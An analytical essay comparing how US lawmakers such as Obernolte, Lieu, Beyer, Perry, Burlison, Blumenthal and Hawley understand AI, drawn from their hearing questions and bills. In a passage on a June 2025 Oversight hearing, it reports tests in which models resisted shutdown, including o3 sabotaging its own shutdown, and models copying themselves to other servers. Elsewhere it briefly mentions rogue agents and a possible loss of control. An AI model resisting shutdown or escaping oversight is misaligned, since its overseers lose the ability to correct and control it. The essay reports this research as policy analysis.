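Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the House's AI task force, has an engineering degree from Caltech and a master's in AI from UCLA, according to the think tank ITIF's profile *Jay Obernolte*. He also owns a video game studio. No other member has a graduate degree in AI, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers debate AI's impact on white-collar jobs as disruption fears grow*.

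In May 2025 the House was working on a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement to an Energy and Commerce subcommittee, Obernolte (2025) answered colleagues who had criticised this moratorium. The Senate removed it from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1. By February 2026 Obernolte was describing a national framework that would work with state law, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026).

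That July he introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), it would set duties for developers of the most advanced models, depending on their size. The duties include publishing model cards, which describe a model and how the developer tested it. His main partner was Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had attacked the moratorium a year earlier. His 2025 position alone could have given the false impression that he opposed all AI regulation.

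Lieu, a California Democrat, has a computer science degree from Stanford. In January 2023 he introduced a House resolution that ChatGPT had written. He has since said that AI could "destroy the world, literally", according to *What Washington Says About AGI*. He also wants more AI research. In April 2026 he and Obernolte combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals in a bill covering research, standards and federal use of AI, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership*, 2026). Three months later he was a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

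Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, used neural networks to study particle collisions in the 1990s. *What Washington Says About AGI* expresses the view that he understands AI safety better than anyone else in Congress. His questions to Michael Kratsios about anonymous chip rental are good evidence for this, because he anticipated how a customer could get around the answer.

Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, made his career selling cars. He went back to school in 2022, according to Nover's *Rep. Don Beyer goes back to school*, and was still enrolled at 75. George Mason University (2024) confirmed that he was working towards a master's in AI and machine learning.

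At a Joint Economic Committee hearing in June 2024, Beyer asked Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute about the limits of explainability, meaning how far anyone can say why an AI system made a decision. He mentioned AI that decides whether an insurer will approve a treatment, and asked what lawmakers could "really demand". Thierer called it "a fool's errand" to try to explain a model's inner workings before release (Miller, 2024, *Joint Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth*). He preferred to judge the model's outputs.

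Beyer accepted this as a matter of balance. His question was well informed, since nobody can trace a decision through billions of parameters in a way a patient could follow. But a patient who has been refused treatment doesn't need such a trace. The law could instead require the insurer to give reasons a doctor can check and to let a person review the refusal, though Beyer did not suggest this.

Later in the hearing he argued against licensing AI. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission and a fellow Democrat, had told him that licences would lock in the advantage of established companies. This is a good argument against licensing every AI product, but a weaker one against the licences that Sam Altman proposed in 2023, which would have covered only the most powerful models, because few small companies can afford to train those anyway.

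### Vocabulary, beliefs, concern and policy

A member may know the technical terms, hold correct beliefs about what AI can do, worry about a catastrophe or favour strict rules, but each of these is weak evidence of the others. Beyer opposes licences even though he takes the danger of AGI seriously and has said he does not want to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously". Hawley, a lawyer, proposed licences within months of his first AI hearing.

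A House Oversight Committee hearing on the federal government's use of AI, held on 5 June 2025, has several examples. Thirty-four members took a turn, and many Democrats used theirs to criticise DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, for collecting personal data. They put most of their questions to Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard.

Some of these questions went beyond DOGE. Emily Randall, a Washington Democrat, asked why government AI needed higher standards than private AI. According to the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Schneier said that the importance of the decision mattered more than who was making it. Society has had thousands of years to learn how to catch human mistakes, he said, but AI makes different ones. One safeguard he suggested was letting AI approve easy benefits claims while people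 reviewed every refusal. Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked which official or agency was responsible for preventing government AI from violating civil rights. Schneier did not think there was one.

Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican with no computing degree, asked the sharpest question about advanced AI. He said some models had ignored commands to shut down during tests, and he entered a report by Apollo Research into the record. He was right about the tests. In one series by another group, Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow it. Perry overstated the results when he said a model had preserved itself on a different server, because the files that models copied in Apollo's tests were fakes. He also talked about training data "polluted with Chinese propaganda", which neither group was testing.

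Perry wanted to know why the committee was encouraging agencies to adopt AI, even for nuclear security, before anyone had solved this problem. When Linda Miller, who runs an anti-fraud company, recommended frameworks for responsible AI, he asked whether they adequately addressed the danger. She said that agencies would at least consider it. Perry replied that he wanted to know AI was right before it got the nuclear codes. He had seen the weakness in her answer. A framework can require an agency to manage a risk, but nobody yet knew how to reliably keep a model from resisting shutdown.

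Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for the budget bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium. She asked all five witnesses whether they could predict what AI would be like in one, five or ten years. None could, and Schneier answered, "Not a chance." Greene had made an effective argument against a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws without using any technical terms. She did not mention a weakness in it, that a state law written in 2025 may be just as badly suited to the AI of 2035. Melanie Stansbury, a New Mexico Democrat who has worked on scientific modelling, agreed with Greene about the moratorium, while Obernolte, who has a degree in AI, had defended it two weeks earlier.

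Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, was clearly worried about catastrophe. She said that whoever built the first AI "super weapon" would control the world, and asked whether the government should create a "guardian AI", trained on American principles, to fight a Chinese one. Schneier said this was not yet possible. Her idea would require solving the alignment problem, which is how to make a very powerful system follow the principles its makers choose.

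### Six members in June and September 2025

All six members who attended the Oversight subcommittee's September hearing on the future of AI had also spoken in June. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican and former programmer, spoke in June about how the government buys technology and detects fraud. In September he began by quoting the British mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design even better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Good called it the last invention people would need to make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, but Burlison's quotation left out that condition.

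He then asked Samuel Hammond about AI that improves itself and submitted an article on AlphaEvolve, a Google system that designs algorithms. AlphaEvolve uses language models to suggest changes to a program, scores each new version with another program, and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and the record since 1969 had been 49.

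AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the training of Google's own Gemini models, cutting the total time by about 1 percent. Burlison's example of AI helping to build AI was therefore real, though the gain was small and engineers still decided what to work on.

A moment later Burlison compared AI to a tractor, which lets one farmer do the work of many, and said "you need the individual". That is hard to reconcile with Good's prediction, since a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task would not need a person to direct it. In his second turn Burlison asked how anyone could give AI the right values when people could not agree on what free speech means. Hammond called this "an unsolved problem", particularly once systems act on their own. Burlison thanked him and then talked about privacy and unwanted phone calls.

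Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired both hearings for much of the time, made a similar change. In June she complained about government computers running COBOL, a programming language she had learned in 1999. In September she asked when AI would create its own AI, and what would worry Hammond most when it did. He said people might lose control of the AI systems or of who had access to them. Mace said she pictured AI hacking every electricity grid at once. She understood that the damage could be enormous, but she went on to talk about cybersecurity and did not ask how people might lose control of the systems themselves. *What Washington Says About AGI* describes both Mace and Burlison as concerned only about China, which is too narrow given these questions.

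John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, told Hammond that Hammond had predicted the singularity for 2026, though Hammond had just called that date "pretty aggressive" and said he leaned towards 2029. McGuire admitted that he had "a lot to learn". By April 2026 he was asking a much harder question, whether military AI might refuse a lawful order.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, talked about jobs at both hearings. In June he said that AI had already eliminated 214,000 jobs, but the layoffs he listed at four companies came to only 34,000. In September, Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association assured him that displaced workers would learn new skills. Crane reasonably objected that people had once told coal miners to learn to code, and AI was now taking over that work.

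Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who advised the Obama White House on technology, described seeing AI and about five workers replace 40 people in an IT department, according to the House Oversight Committee's record. He later asked what the promised new jobs would be, and Fabrizio suggested AI data scientists and AI ethicists. The question was difficult to answer because it also matters how many new jobs there will be.

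### Blumenthal, Hawley and Klobuchar since 2023

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley have the longest records at hearings on frontier AI.

| Subject | Blumenthal, May 2023 | Blumenthal by autumn 2026 | Hawley, May 2023 | Hawley by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Called mass unemployment perhaps "the biggest nightmare" | Included damage to jobs among the risks federal testers should study | Put lost jobs first in a list of harms | Had sponsored a bill to make companies report layoffs caused by AI |
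| Superhuman or uncontrolled AI | Took a warning about extinction to be about jobs | Wanted tests for loss of control | Left it off his list | Held a hearing on rogue agents; unsure about extinction |
| Regulation | Testing, disclosure and liability | A federal testing programme | A right to sue; distrusted a new agency | Liability for companies, plus the testing programme |

Blumenthal learned early about the danger of uncontrolled AI, most likely from the written testimony of the July 2023 witnesses. He was speaking about extinction within ten weeks of misreading Altman's warning, long before any AI agent had broken into another company's computers.

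The two senators' legislation changed more slowly. Their September 2023 outline did not mention loss of control, but their September 2025 bill did. Aides may have written both documents, and the phrase had become much more common in Washington by 2025, but the senators still endorsed a remedy for the danger.

Hawley changed his mind about the dangers more than about the remedy. In 2023 he wanted people to be able to sue AI companies, and he applied the same idea to chatbots in 2025 and rogue agents in 2026. *What Washington Says About AGI* counts him among the members who take AGI seriously, citing his remark that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." That remark states his values, so his letter to Altman about the Hugging Face breach is much better evidence of what he thinks AI can do.

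Amy Klobuchar's main concerns hardly changed. She asked about false election information in May 2023 and fake political videos that July. In June 2024 she told the Joint Economic Committee that the threat to democracy was a "hair on fire moment", and in September she was still trying to pass her bills on election deepfakes. She also asked Thierer whether he agreed with a risk-based approach to regulation, joking that it was "kind of a softball". She put nearly the same question to Altman in May 2025, when leading models were far more capable than the ChatGPT she had tested two years earlier.

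Her consistency is reasonable up to a point, because she chaired the Senate committee responsible for election rules until 2025 and deepfakes had become easier to make. But in June 2024 she quoted a columnist's view that nobody could know whether AI was leading people "to heaven or hell", and her questions at these hearings did not explore how AI might lead to the worse outcome.

### Why members differ

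Committee work explains part of the difference. Burlison's knowledge of superintelligence was apparent in September 2025, at a hearing on the future of AI, but not in June, at a hearing on government efficiency. An observer who saw only the June hearing would have underestimated him. Klobuchar's committee gave her a practical reason to concentrate on elections.

Members also draw on the knowledge of staff and colleagues. David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, joked in June 2024 that members get to "read things that smart people write for us". Some offices also take on scientists as temporary fellows, who can explain a technical paper or draft a question about it. In May 2023, Beyer told reporters that Obernolte would be among the first people he consulted once he had a rough draft of an AI bill, according to the Press Herald. One trained member can therefore improve the work of others in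 ways that a hearing transcript will not show.

Length of service explains much less. Klobuchar, who joined the Senate in 2007, changed her questions less than Blumenthal, who joined in 2011, or Hawley, who joined in 2019. Subramanyam was in his first year in Congress when he asked about replacement jobs. At a job fair in his district, he had met many IT graduates who could not find work, and his constituents had probably taught him more than seniority could. Greene likewise mentioned the manufacturers in her district when she argued that states should be able to protect jobs.

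Party seems to affect concern about catastrophe more than awareness of AGI. *What Washington Says About AGI* lists 21 members as taking AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and one independent, Bernie Sanders. It describes seven of them as showing little or no concern about catastrophe, and six of those seven are Republicans.

The author also argues that "those who know the technology fear it", because Foster, Lieu and Beyer are among the members most concerned about safety. This argument starts with worried members and then looks for technical backgrounds, but a fairer test would start with everyone who has a technical background. Obernolte, who has the most relevant degree, is not on the author's list. Burlison wrote software and Mace learned to program, and the author counts neither as worried about safety. Of these six members, the three who are worried are Democrats and the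 other three are Republicans. Even if party made no difference, a split that clean would happen by chance one time in ten. Six people picked with hindsight are not enough to settle whether training or party matters more.

The wider data are also limited. They consist of transcripts, bills, public statements and that author's AI-assigned scores, which leave out more than a quarter of Congress.

Events can also change what members say faster than training does. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who was leaving the industry, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Rozen reported that some of the calls for new rules that followed came from members who had seldom taken a forceful part in the debate. Both parties were already offering proposals after that summer's cyber incidents, according to IAPP.

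Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, joined Sanders that month in proposing to ban superintelligence. In a statement from Sanders's office, he said that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". At the June 2025 Oversight hearing, Casar had joined the argument over whether to subpoena Musk but did not question the witnesses about AI.
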